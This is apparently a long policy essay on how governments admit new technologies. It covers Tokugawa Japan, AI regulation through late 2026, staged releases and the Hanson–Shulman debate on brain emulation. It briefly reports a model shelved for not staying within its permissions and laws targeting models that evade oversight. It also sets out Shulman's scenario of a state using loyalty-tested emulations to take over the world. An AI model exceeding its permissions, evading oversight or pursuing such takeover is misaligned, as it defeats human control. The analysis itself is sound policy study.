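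Perrin was a professor of English, and specialists have disputed much of his story. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), showed that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them against boar and deer. The shogunate and the regional lords also kept guns in their armouries. A simpler explanation for the fall in production is that the wars had ended. After the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38, Japan had no major war for more than two centuries, so rulers had little reason to pay for new or better guns. If that is right, Japan stopped improving its guns rather than giving them up.

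Perrin's critics have the better case on the facts, so the story is a weaker example of restraint. It still shows what can happen when a country stops developing its weapons and others don't.

Other policies did more to widen the gap. In the 1630s the shogunate forbade its subjects to travel abroad, restricted the building of large ships and expelled the Portuguese. That left the Dutch as the only Europeans who could trade with Japan, from a small island at Nagasaki. These bans had no trial period and no review date, so they are a poor model of staged admission.

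The government was also informed about events abroad. It required the Dutch to report on them, and it learned how Britain had defeated China in the war of 1839 to 1842. In 1844 the Dutch king wrote to warn the shogun that Japan could not stay closed, but officials declined his advice. Some regional lords acted sooner, and by the early 1850s the Saga domain was casting iron cannon with the help of a Dutch manual.

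Commodore Matthew Perry sailed into Edo Bay with four American warships in July 1853, two of them steamers. He returned with a larger fleet the next year, and Japan agreed to open two ports to American ships. Under treaties with the United States and four European powers in 1858, Japan opened more ports, gave up control of its tariffs and let foreign consuls try their own citizens for crimes in Japan. The foreign courts lasted until 1899, and Japan did not regain full control of its tariffs until 1911. Anger at the treaties helped bring down the shogunate amid a civil war.

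A larger stock of matchlocks would not have allowed Japan to match Perry, whose advantage lay in steamships and heavy guns. Those came from an industrial economy, and Japan would have needed much of that economy to match him. China had never stopped using guns and still lost to Britain.

Japan caught up once its government changed course. It bought ships and rifles, hired foreign engineers and sent students abroad. Comin and Hobijn estimate that Japan's income per person was 42 percent of the average for today's rich countries in 1870, 56 percent by 1920, and 26 percent above the average by 1980. Japan also adopted technologies invented in the twentieth century with shorter lags than most rich countries. Its late start did not keep it behind permanently, but foreigners had set its tariffs for decades.

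### What made a lag cheap or costly

A country that delays a technology loses less if it can buy or copy it later. European farmers could plant genetically modified seed within a season of a change in the law, and American stem cell researchers could read the work of British and Israeli laboratories. Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023 and allowed it again about four weeks later. Copying is harder for a country without researchers in the field, and buying depends on a willing seller. Japan had many willing sellers in the 1860s, when Western merchants competed for its business, but if a country wants advanced chips today, the chipmakers' governments may object to the sale.

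How far a cautious country falls behind also depends on how much it would have gained from the technology. On Comin and Hobijn's figures, a country that adopts *every* technology ten years late is about 18 percent poorer. Delaying a single crop trait costs far less, especially if the country can import the harvest. All these lags occurred while the leading economies grew by a few percent a year at most. If a technology made them grow far faster, each year of delay would cost more.

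In the three cases, falling behind mattered most when it weakened a country's security. Europe's maize was less resistant to insects, but this did not expose Europe to threats from other countries. A country that falls behind economically can spend decades catching up, as Japan did, but one that falls behind militarily may have to accept a stronger country's terms before it can catch up. Japan shortened its period of weakness by buying what it lacked, but it could not buy a fleet between Perry's first and second visits.

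Perry's warships, like the crash in Tempe, are a dramatic example but a poor guide to how often such things happen. Caution has also had famous successes. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide in 1960 and 1961 because she wanted better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children elsewhere, and going without it did not make American medicine fall behind.

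Statistics on the diffusion of technology are biased against late adopters. Comin and Hobijn studied steamships, telephones, electricity and other technologies that proved useful, so every late country in their data was missing something good. Nobody has compiled matching figures for technologies such as asbestos or leaded petrol, where adopting late was an advantage.

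## How are governments admitting advanced AI now, and has caution cost them anything?

At the end of 2026, a company can release an advanced AI model in Europe or the United States without government permission. China requires approval for AI services offered to its own public. The European Union and three American states make developers of the most powerful models test them or disclose how they manage the risks, while most other governments let companies decide how to stage their releases. People under the stricter laws don't seem to use AI less. Europe builds far fewer advanced models than the United States or China, but it was already behind before its AI law applied.

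### What must a developer show, and when?

Most of these laws deal with *general-purpose models*, which can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots. American lawmakers call the most powerful ones *frontier models*.

| Place | Before or at release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Documentation for all general-purpose models, plus tests and a risk assessment for the most powerful | Incident reports; the Commission can demand information, test a model, restrict it or fine its developer |
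| US federal government | Nothing compulsory; up to 30 days of early access for officials if the developer agrees | General law; outside audits under a voluntary accord |
| California, New York (from 2027) and Illinois (mostly from 2028) | A published safety framework and a report on each new model | Incident reports; yearly outside audits in Illinois |
| China | A security assessment and registration for services offered to the public | Labels on AI-made content; officials can order changes or suspend a service |
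| United Kingdom | Nothing compulsory; a government institute tests some models by agreement | Existing regulators and general law |
| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | No general safety test for models | General law, including rules on data and online content |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then look for dangerous weaknesses, reduce the risks, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed a voluntary code of practice, under which they have agreed to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model's risks by the time of release. The office can ask questions about the report, but it does not issue a licence.

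The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict access to it and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff that summer, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

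On 29 August the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information. Some asked about safety, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already in use, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also reports an open letter in which campaign groups and researchers complained that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check, for example, how much computing power a company used and whether its test results are accurate.

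The part of the AI Act closest to staged admission has not started yet. It covers "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, and requires sellers to show that a system meets set standards before selling it. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices and lifts. The official reasons, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), were that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the authorities. A system already on sale when the duties begin is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly, so the delay rewards firms for launching before the checks are required.

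On 2 December 2026, the EU banned the sale and use of AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. That day, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### The United States relies on promises and on its states

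In late May 2026 President Trump called off a ceremony to sign an order on testing frontier models after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and his former AI adviser David Sacks objected. He signed a very similar order on 2 June. Under it, a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Earlier drafts allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The order forbids officials to turn the scheme into a compulsory licence, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The administration finished the detailed framework in August, but the official who confirmed this would not describe its contents to CBS News.

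Six companies signed the White House accord of 29 September. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have independent board members oversee both. The promises do not include holding back a release until the auditor is satisfied. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

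Three states have gone further by passing laws. California's law has applied since January 2026, New York's starts in January 2027, and most of the duties under Illinois's begin in January 2028. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and put most of the duties on large companies, which must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. New York's legislature first passed a bill that would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version relies on disclosure.

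The Illinois law is the first to require a yearly independent audit. It also addresses the gap in rules about sales that OpenAI's Medicare breach in Australia exposed. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, the required plan must cover catastrophic risks from models that a company uses only internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The maximum penalty is $3 million per violation, which is small for the companies the law covers.

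These laws apply to any developer whose models people in the three states can use, so they cover every major developer. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes them as effectively a national framework and notes that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. Companies may prefer three similar laws to a different one in every state.

Not every state has become stricter. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with one that mainly requires notices to consumers. A privacy group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements.

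Congress could still replace the state laws. As first written, the House's leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from adding their own requirements on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and one of the bill's two main sponsors is rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

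### China checks first, and Britain and the Gulf mostly do not

China's rules of August 2023 require a company to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a chatbot or similar service. Under the national standard, the company must write at least 2,000 test questions. Assessors draw at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless ones.

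Many of the risks on the list are political, so a Chinese model can pass while still being able to help a skilled hacker. The procedure also delayed releases at first. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August. Yet Chinese companies have built models that compete with American ones, partly because the assessment covers only services offered to the public in China. Research, internal use and services for foreigners are exempt, so a developer can keep training its next model while it waits for permission to sell the last one.

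Britain has no law specifically for frontier models. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests some of them before release with the developers' permission, but it cannot stop a launch. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want to attract AI companies and data centres, and neither has a general law requiring developers to prove that a model is safe. Both countries restrict what people may publish online, so their permissiveness about AI does not extend to every use of it.

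### A sandbox for prescriptions

Utah has an office that can relax a rule for one company for a limited time. In January 2026 it began letting Doctronic, a health start-up, use AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The trial covers about 190 common drugs and excludes addictive painkillers, drugs for attention disorders and injections. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software may act alone. The company must report data to the state and carries malpractice insurance that covers the software.

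Doctronic had given Utah results from 500 urgent-care cases, in which its treatment plans matched those of doctors 99.2 percent of the time. The results are encouraging but limited evidence, because the company supplied them and an urgent-care visit is not much like a renewal. Even if the doctors find no errors in the 250 cases they check, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The trial will reveal a fault that affects one patient in twenty, but the state could easily miss one that affects one in a thousand unless it keeps checking after the software starts to act alone.

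Evidence on older regulatory sandboxes covers investment more than safety. Britain's financial regulator has run one since 2016, and Giulio Cornelli and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms raised about 15 percent more capital after joining it. The EU's AI Act requires every member country to set up at least one AI sandbox. A company that follows the agreed sandbox plan in good faith will not face fines under the act but must still pay for any damage it causes.

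### How companies stage their own releases

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages because it worried that people would use it to write fake news. It published a small version in February, two larger ones during the year and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI set the stages itself and needed no outside approval to move from one to the next.

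Developers now usually test a frontier model themselves, give some outside evaluators access, and publish a *system card* describing the tests, the results and the safeguards. Outside evaluators may find faults that the developer missed. But the company usually decides which evaluators get access and for how long, and it can publish the card late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the first model card for it weeks later.

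A company can also release a model in stages, based on who the users are instead of how many machines they run. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, to about 50 organisations, and in June it expanded access to about 200. This is meant to let defenders repair their systems before attackers have the same tool. Trump's June order lets federal officials help choose the early users of such models if the developer takes part in the voluntary scheme, though Mondaq notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing them.

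In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. The decision shows that a company will sometimes give up a launch because of its own test results. No federal law required OpenAI to do so, and a rival with similar results could have gone ahead.

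### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, describes promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguards Y in place". If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays the model. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, it will have filters that block such requests and security strong enough to keep criminals from stealing the model. If-then commitments place little burden on developers unless the ability appears, so people who disagree about whether it will appear can still agree on the rule.

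Anthropic applied one in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger filters and security. It had not shown that the model would help people with basic technical training to make such weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. Waiting for proof would have defeated the purpose, so in practice the "if" is often met once a developer can't rule out the danger.

This approach depends on the developer's tests, which may miss an ability that a clever user later finds. A company can also rewrite its own commitment when it becomes inconvenient. The compute thresholds in the state laws and the EU's act avoid some of these problems, because calculations are easier to count than abilities are to measure. But they are a cruder guide to danger, since a well-designed model can do more with fewer calculations.

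*Radical Optionality* suggests that governments make such commitments too, setting rules in advance that take effect only when needed. The FRONTIER Act contains a similar provision. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the US commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model if the secretary finds that the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". That condition is much vaguer than one that names an ability and a test. In *Import AI 456*, Anthropic co-founder Clark supports the proposals in *Radical Optionality* but warns that a determined government can turn a modest power into a far more forceful one than intended.

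### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there until 28 April. The order came suddenly and affected only one country, so economists could use it to measure the economic cost of a ban.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) studied Italy's ChatGPT ban using the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italian output with the change elsewhere over the same days, to avoid counting a shared holiday or slow week as an effect of the ban. Italian output fell by about 50 percent in the first two working days and then recovered. Google searches and data from Tor,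 a network that hides users' locations, showed a rise in the use of tools for getting around the block.

Losing half of output for two days equals losing one day's work, or about 0.4 percent of a working year. Even this may be too high. In a second paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky measured the quantity and quality of daily output from more than 36,000 users. Without ChatGPT, less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The average effect therefore combines gains and losses.

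Investors took the ban more seriously. Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI returned about 9 percent less during the ban than shares in less exposed ones. Nobody knew then how long the ban would last, so the price changes probably partly reflected fears of a long one.

None of this measures the harm from a ban that lasts for years. Programmers in 2023 had used ChatGPT for only four months, and many got around the block within days. Today's models do much more of a programmer's work, so losing them would hurt more. But a company that had years to adjust could switch to a permitted product.

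### Late products and slow adopters

Several AI products have reached the EU late. Google's chatbot Bard arrived in July 2023, less than four months after its first release in the United States and Britain. Anthropic's Claude took ten months. Apple's AI features came to European iPhones five months after American ones, and Meta's assistant took almost a year and a half.

The Irish data protection regulator held up Bard by asking for more information about privacy, and Apple blamed the EU's competition law for its delay. The AI Act did not cause these delays, because its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. A government can therefore slow AI down without having decided anything about AI. The delays were short by historical standards. On Comin and Hobijn's figures, a country that got *every* technology ten months late would be less than 2 percent poorer. These delays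 affected only single products, and close substitutes were already on sale.

Cautious countries do not appear to trail in AI use either. Microsoft estimated the share of working-age people who used AI in the second half of 2025 by adjusting data from its own products for differences in devices and internet access. The United Arab Emirates led with 64 percent, followed by Singapore with 61. Ireland and France had about 44 percent and Spain 42, all well ahead of the United States, which came 24th with 28 percent. Microsoft's data cover some countries' devices better than others, so small differences mean little, but the gap between France and the United States is large, at about 16 percentage points.

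Countries under the same law differ even more. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 42 percent of Danish firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, compared with 5 percent of Romanian ones. The EU average was 20 percent, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier. The US Census Bureau found about 18 percent of American firms using AI late in 2025, but it also counts smaller firms, which tend to use it less.

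Income explains a good part of the pattern. Anthropic's Economic Index (2025) found that a country with 1 percent higher income per person used Claude about 0.7 percent more per person. Denmark also has larger firms, better digital skills and more office work than Romania. The United Arab Emirates has high incomes and a government that promotes AI in schools and public services, so light rules can't explain all of its lead.

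These surveys mostly count people who use AI at all, so a French student who asks a chatbot one question a month may count the same as an American company that has handed half its programming to AI agents. The gap between countries in how intensively they use AI could therefore widen, as Comin and Mestieri found with older technologies, without the headline figures showing it.

Europe is more clearly behind in producing AI. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten argued that the EU's AI Act is a reason Europe's industry is weak. Another asked for evidence that the act did more harm than Europe's usual economic, cultural and regulatory problems. The timing favours the second commenter, because when the act came into force in August 2024, American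 companies already had the leading models, much more investment and most of the computing power. Companies may have stayed away earlier because they expected strict rules, but Europe lags similarly in search engines and smartphones, which never had an equivalent of the AI Act.

### Would safety rules cost America its lead?

Overriding America's state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, according to a 2025 estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that lobbies for the tech industry. Almost all of this is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general,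 most of which have nothing to do with catastrophic risks.

Scott Alexander argued on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2025 that safety rules would reduce the United States' lead over China very little. America's main advantage is computing power, and he estimated that the safety laws then under discussion would add about 1 percent to AI companies' costs. The next round, with outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, might add "another 1%". He thought chip exports to China mattered much more, and complained that some people who oppose safety rules because of the race with China support selling it chips. He also doubted that safety rules would slow America relative to China at all, since they could help it keep its lead, for instance by making companies guard their models better against theft.

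If American developers had ten times as much computing power as Chinese ones, using 1 percent of it for safety would reduce their advantage to 9.9 times. A developer whose computing power grows fourfold each year would make up that 1 percent in less than three days.

The best reply is that some rules delay developers or limit training, and a company's compliance budget reflects little of that loss. One reader pointed out that some safety advocates want to cap the computing power in any training run at the level of the latest frontier models. If that computing power would otherwise grow fourfold a year, a developer could use only a quarter of what it would have had after one year, and a sixteenth after two. Another reader said that verifying the location of chips would mean redesigning how companies sell chips and run data centres, so "another 1%" was far too low. A compulsory 90-day review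 before each release would delay sales by far more than three days, though a developer could keep training its next model in the meantime, as Baidu could in China.

Alexander's estimate is probably right for the American laws passed so far, which mostly require companies to write plans, publish reports and hire auditors, but we can learn little from it about a cap or a pause. A third reader similarly argued that a country can sensibly adopt light rules alone, but that heavy rules make little sense without an international agreement.

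His opponents can still worry that the first kind of rule leads to the second, since California required disclosure in 2025 and Illinois added mandatory audits the next year. But Colorado weakened its law before the courts had ruled on it, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, and Trump cut the proposed review from 90 days to 30 and left it voluntary.

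## How would brain emulation be admitted?

Nobody has emulated a human brain, so no government has had to decide whether to allow it. Robin Hanson argued in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that a ban would only delay emulation and make its arrival rougher. He expects companies to develop emulations and sell their labour once regulators agree. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, expects a government to take over the first successful project before regulators finish their work. Hanson's case against a ban has several weak points, but it gives a good reason to begin trials early, while emulations are still too expensive to copy in large numbers.

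### Which technology will come last?

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that how much warning people get before brain emulation arrives depends on which of its three required technologies comes last: cheap computers, detailed brain scans or models of brain cells.

If cheap enough computing is the last requirement to be met, scientists will know how to build an emulation but will not be able to afford to run many. Everyone can watch the price fall, and many groups will be ready when running emulations becomes affordable. If brain scanning is the last requirement, people will still see the change coming, but few will take part at first. If cell models are the last requirement, one group may solve the final problem without warning, when computers are already cheap.

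Cell models look furthest behind. Biologists mapped the wiring of a nematode's 302 neurons in 1986, yet decades later they still could not simulate everything the worm does. In October 2024 a collaboration published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used this map to build a model that correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming, although it treated the neurons as nearly identical units. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. A human brain has more than a million times that volume.

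A wiring map does not show how each cell responds to a signal. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, therefore covers the recording of brain activity as well as mapping and modelling.

Computers are closer to what emulation requires. For one calculation in 1994, Hanson assumed that a brain model needs 10^15 instructions a second and 10^15 bits of fast memory. A single Nvidia H100 chip now performs about that many simple operations a second, though matching the memory would take about 1,600 chips. Other estimates of the computing power required are at least a thousand times higher. Still, computers may well be cheap by the time scientists understand the cells, and in that case society would have the least warning before emulation arrived. Hanson recommends speeding up research on cell models, which would make that case less likely.

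He also assumed that emulations would arrive before other AI could do most human work. AI has advanced so much since he wrote the book that the opposite order now looks more likely. In that case, emulations would add much less to a country's workforce, so a cautious country would lose less by refusing them and his argument about bans would be weaker.

### Why the first cities would gain

Hanson expects cities to benefit from being the first to host emulations, partly because emulations can run faster than people, and those that do need to be close together. A person reacts in about a tenth of a second. An emulation running a thousand times faster reacts in a ten-thousandth of a second, and light travels only 30 kilometres in that time. Since a signal has to go there and back, two such emulations could hold a natural conversation only if their computers were within about 15 kilometres of each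 other.

Newcomers would therefore want to join the cities where other emulations already worked. Those cities would also have the power supply and the cooling, which Hanson thinks could take up half of a city's volume. So a city that started with light rules could gain a lead that other cities would struggle to overcome, even with looser rules.

This advantage might take time to appear, however. In the 1994 essay, Hanson expected early emulations to work mostly with ordinary people, so much faster hardware would seldom be worth buying. In a talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012), he said that emulations running at human speed could hold virtual meetings across the Earth without noticing a delay. Rival cities might catch up during this early period, as San Francisco did with Phoenix in driverless taxis.

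### Would a ban only delay it?

Hanson expected voters to demand a ban, and one of his examples shows why. Suppose an emulated contract lawyer is willing to make copies of herself as long as each copy can earn enough to pay for its hardware and a tolerable life. She keeps making copies until lawyers' wages fall to that level. Many human lawyers lose their jobs, although the total number of lawyers has risen.

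He opposes a ban because he expects some country to develop emulations anyway, unless there is a world government or a strong international agreement. Meanwhile, computers get cheaper, which makes the eventual change more sudden and more unequal. He concludes that politicians would do better to tax emulations and compensate the people who lose out because of them.

Hanson has held to the first claim, saying in the 2012 talk that only "very draconian intervention globally" could stop wages from falling. Countries have jointly held back from human cloning for decades, but cloning doesn't provide a cheap workforce. The number of groups that could succeed is a better guide than cloning. In a 2008 debate, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson supposed that once a project with a 1 percent chance of success cost less than $1 billion, dozens of groups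 would try. With 36 independent projects, each with that chance, the probability that at least one succeeds would be about 30 percent.

If the few countries with the best brain scientists and the most computers all banned such projects, that number would be much smaller. A ban might still fail eventually, as Hanson says, but a 30-year delay could be very valuable to a society that used it well.

He therefore claims that delay makes the change more sudden. Suppose the hardware for one emulation costs 64 times a worker's wage when scientists first succeed, and the cost halves every two years. Emulations take 12 years to become as cheap as people, and workers, schools and legislators can use that time to adjust. If a ban delays the first emulation by 20 years while computers keep improving, the hardware will cost a sixteenth of a wage from the start, and employers will want to replace people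 immediately.

This holds only if the ban stops work on emulation but not progress in computers. That is likely, because people want computers for many other purposes. A ban matters less if cell models are the last technology to be ready, because the change will then be sudden even without one. Hanson expected delay to make the arrival of nanotechnology, the building of objects atom by atom, less sudden, because ordinary manufacturing would have caught up with more of what it could do.

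The example also assumes that people don't use the 20 years to prepare. Hanson advises them to own shares and property instead of relying on wages, and wants laws that let investors lend to emulations, both of which take time. A country that had spent 20 years preparing might cope better with a sudden change than an unprepared country would with a gradual one, although governments seldom prepare for something they have forbidden.

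Hanson's argument is stronger against banning trials than against limiting use. While one emulation costs as much as 64 workers, nobody will run emulations in large numbers to save on wages. A government could license a few and study them with little risk that they would spread through the economy. If it also banned trials, it would miss the chance to study emulations when they would be easiest to control.

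Hanson's claim about inequality depends on costs. If scanning a new person costs far more than copying an existing emulation, employers will prefer copies of the first few, who have more experience and have proved they can do the work. Hanson thought billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job. Cheaper computers would increase the early emulations' lead by letting them run faster and gain experience sooner. But scanning may also become cheaper during the delay, which would let more people enter at the start. A government could also refuse to license large-scale copying until, say, a thousand people had been scanned.

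### Would a tax work better?

Hanson prefers a tax because emulations would increase total wealth even as they reduced wages. People who owned land or shares could become richer without working, and the government could give the tax revenue to those who would otherwise lose out. Wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax but faster than under a ban.

He acknowledged that officials would have to work out who had lost, and that political systems have often failed to reach such bargains. He also noted that, measured per copy, the tax would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich, and warned that especially heavy taxes might encourage emulations to revolt.

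He did not address the problem that emulations, being software, could move over a communication line to a country with lower taxes. If a national ban fails because other countries don't join it, a national tax could fail for the same reason. A tax on land or power stations would be harder to escape, particularly in a city where fast emulations have to stay close together. A modest tax is therefore more practical than a ban that only one country enforces, but it still requires international agreement.

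### What would a trial involve?

The subject of a trial would be a person, or at least behave like one. In Hanson's scenario the first scans destroy the brain, so a regulator would have to decide who could volunteer. Hanson suggested in his 1994 essay that many early volunteers might be cryonics patients, people who have arranged for a company to freeze their bodies after death in the hope of being revived. He advised them to consider giving explicit permission to be emulated.

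Hanson thought that most early emulations would go mad or attempt suicide because important details, such as hormones, would be slightly wrong. Doctors in an ordinary drug trial can stop the treatment, but researchers who switched off a failed emulation might be killing the patient. In 2008 Hanson described developers cutting corners to save computing power and reduce checks on the emulation's sanity. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an economist should mention when a company's plan involves "torture and murder". Hanson answered that it was not obviously wrong to experiment on a willing emulation.

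A government could make separate decisions about scanning a brain, running the emulation, copying it and letting it work. Copying would need the most new law. If every copy could vote, a company could win an election by buying enough hardware. If copies could not vote, most of the country's minds might soon have no say in its government. Hanson thinks one vote per emulation would work badly. He considers weighting votes by each emulation's speed feasible, but this would require intrusive monitoring.

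Courts would also need rules for which copies to punish for a crime. One possibility in the 1994 essay is to hold every copy responsible for what any of them does and let them insure against that liability. If a country admitted emulations without such rules, its courts would have to settle these questions when millions of copies might already exist.

Limits on copying would be hard to enforce. In the 2008 debate, Hanson quoted his own earlier prediction that cheap emulations would create a large black market unless enforcement was global and severe. He expected modest enforcement to maintain only modest limits.

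### Would regulators get to decide?

In the scenario Hanson described in the 2008 debate on his blog, most projects fail within a decade, and eventually one produces an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative. He could not see how that project would be much more than a year ahead of its closest rivals, because information leaks and there are probably few ways to build an emulation. Its developers' main task would then be to make the emulation cheaper.

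A company would start selling emulations once they cost much less than the wages in some profession. Hanson expected the company to need months or years to win regulatory approval, work out how to sell them and persuade people to accept them at work. The first company to build an emulation might not be the first to sell one. He thought the leading country might dominate the world, but no more than Britain did after the industrial revolution.

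Shulman doubted that a company would get to sell emulations openly. Emulations would drive wages below what a person can live on and upset the military balance, and he very much doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood this would leave them in private hands. He thought governments were even less likely to allow private ownership of emulations than to let private citizens own nuclear missiles.

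Even without a takeover, a regulator might not know about the emulations it was supposed to approve. Shulman pointed out that a company could keep its emulations secret, have them produce music, games and books at high speed, and sell these online without saying who had made them. It could use the income to improve the emulations. A rule that covered only the sale of emulations would not apply to this, just as rules on AI products do not apply to systems that a developer uses internally.

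In Shulman's version of a state project, the government scans only able people it considers loyal. It tests copies of them exhaustively and regularly restores each one from an earlier saved state so that their loyalty doesn't drift. Some copies operate military robots and watch the population, while others work on making emulations more efficient. The project could eventually create a *singleton*, a world in which one decision-making body has final control.

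He expected rapid progress because the project's product would also be its research staff. In his model

yearly addition to knowledge = h × e

where h is the amount of computing hardware and e is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Knowledge, measured in researcher-years, in turn raises e. If e grows exactly in proportion to knowledge, progress doubles at a steady rate. If it grows more slowly, so does progress, and if it grows faster, there is an explosion. Suppose a project with 2,000 human researchers gets enough hardware for 10 million copies. In one day they do about 27,000 researcher-years of work, which would have taken the original staff almost 14 years. Shulman's argument fails if most of the possible improvements have already been found, or if the next ones have to wait for a new factory or a slow experiment.

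Hanson objected that owning emulations does not give a company a special advantage in improving them. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $10,000 a year to run and would rent for $100,000. A company that keeps the engineer for its own research gives up $100,000 in rent, the same amount a rival would pay to hire one. The economist James Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman replied that a company keeping its design secret would not rent emulations to rivals, and that lenders would hesitate if they thought a government might seize the business.

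The other disagreement was about loyalty. Hanson noted that twins fight and political movements split into factions, and he expected the same of copies. He also thought companies would choose whom to scan based on sanity and earning power, not devotion to a cause. Shulman answered that a project could keep returning to saved copies whose loyalty it had already tested.

Shulman then based an objection on Hanson's scenario. Suppose a server farm runs millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, and employers switch to a programming language she doesn't know. The owners want to replace her with copies of Bob, who does. The Alices either accept deletion or fight for the money they need to stay alive. Shulman argued that if humans can control emulations well enough to make them accept deletion, a government can control them well enough to use them to take over the world.

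Hanson replied that owners could avoid revolts by much milder means, such as introducing new versions slowly, avoiding concentrations of copies that would become obsolete at the same time, or letting other copies of Alice own the hardware and switch it off. Some owners might have to promise a cheap retirement at slow speed. Shulman agreed that a variety of societies could work this way, but thought a government with an early lead would be tempted to use the same methods to establish a singleton. He asked how likely that was if a secret state project had a six-month lead. Hanson called this fear paranoid and gave no probability.

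Six months could matter a great deal, because researchers running a thousand times faster than humans would experience it as 500 years. Hanson's comparison with Britain works only if progress depends mainly on factories, customers and experiments, which still run at ordinary speed. He accepted in 2008 that the group which completed the cell models could gain enormous wealth if computers were already cheap, and might seek military power if it thought it was in a war. Cell models now look furthest behind, so this exception may be the most likely case.

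The history of AI so far fits Hanson's view better. Through 2026 the American government has left frontier models in private hands, and Chinese developers have stayed close enough to compete with American ones. But no government has yet faced software that can replace most of its workers and soldiers, so Shulman's prediction is untested.

### Would war pay?

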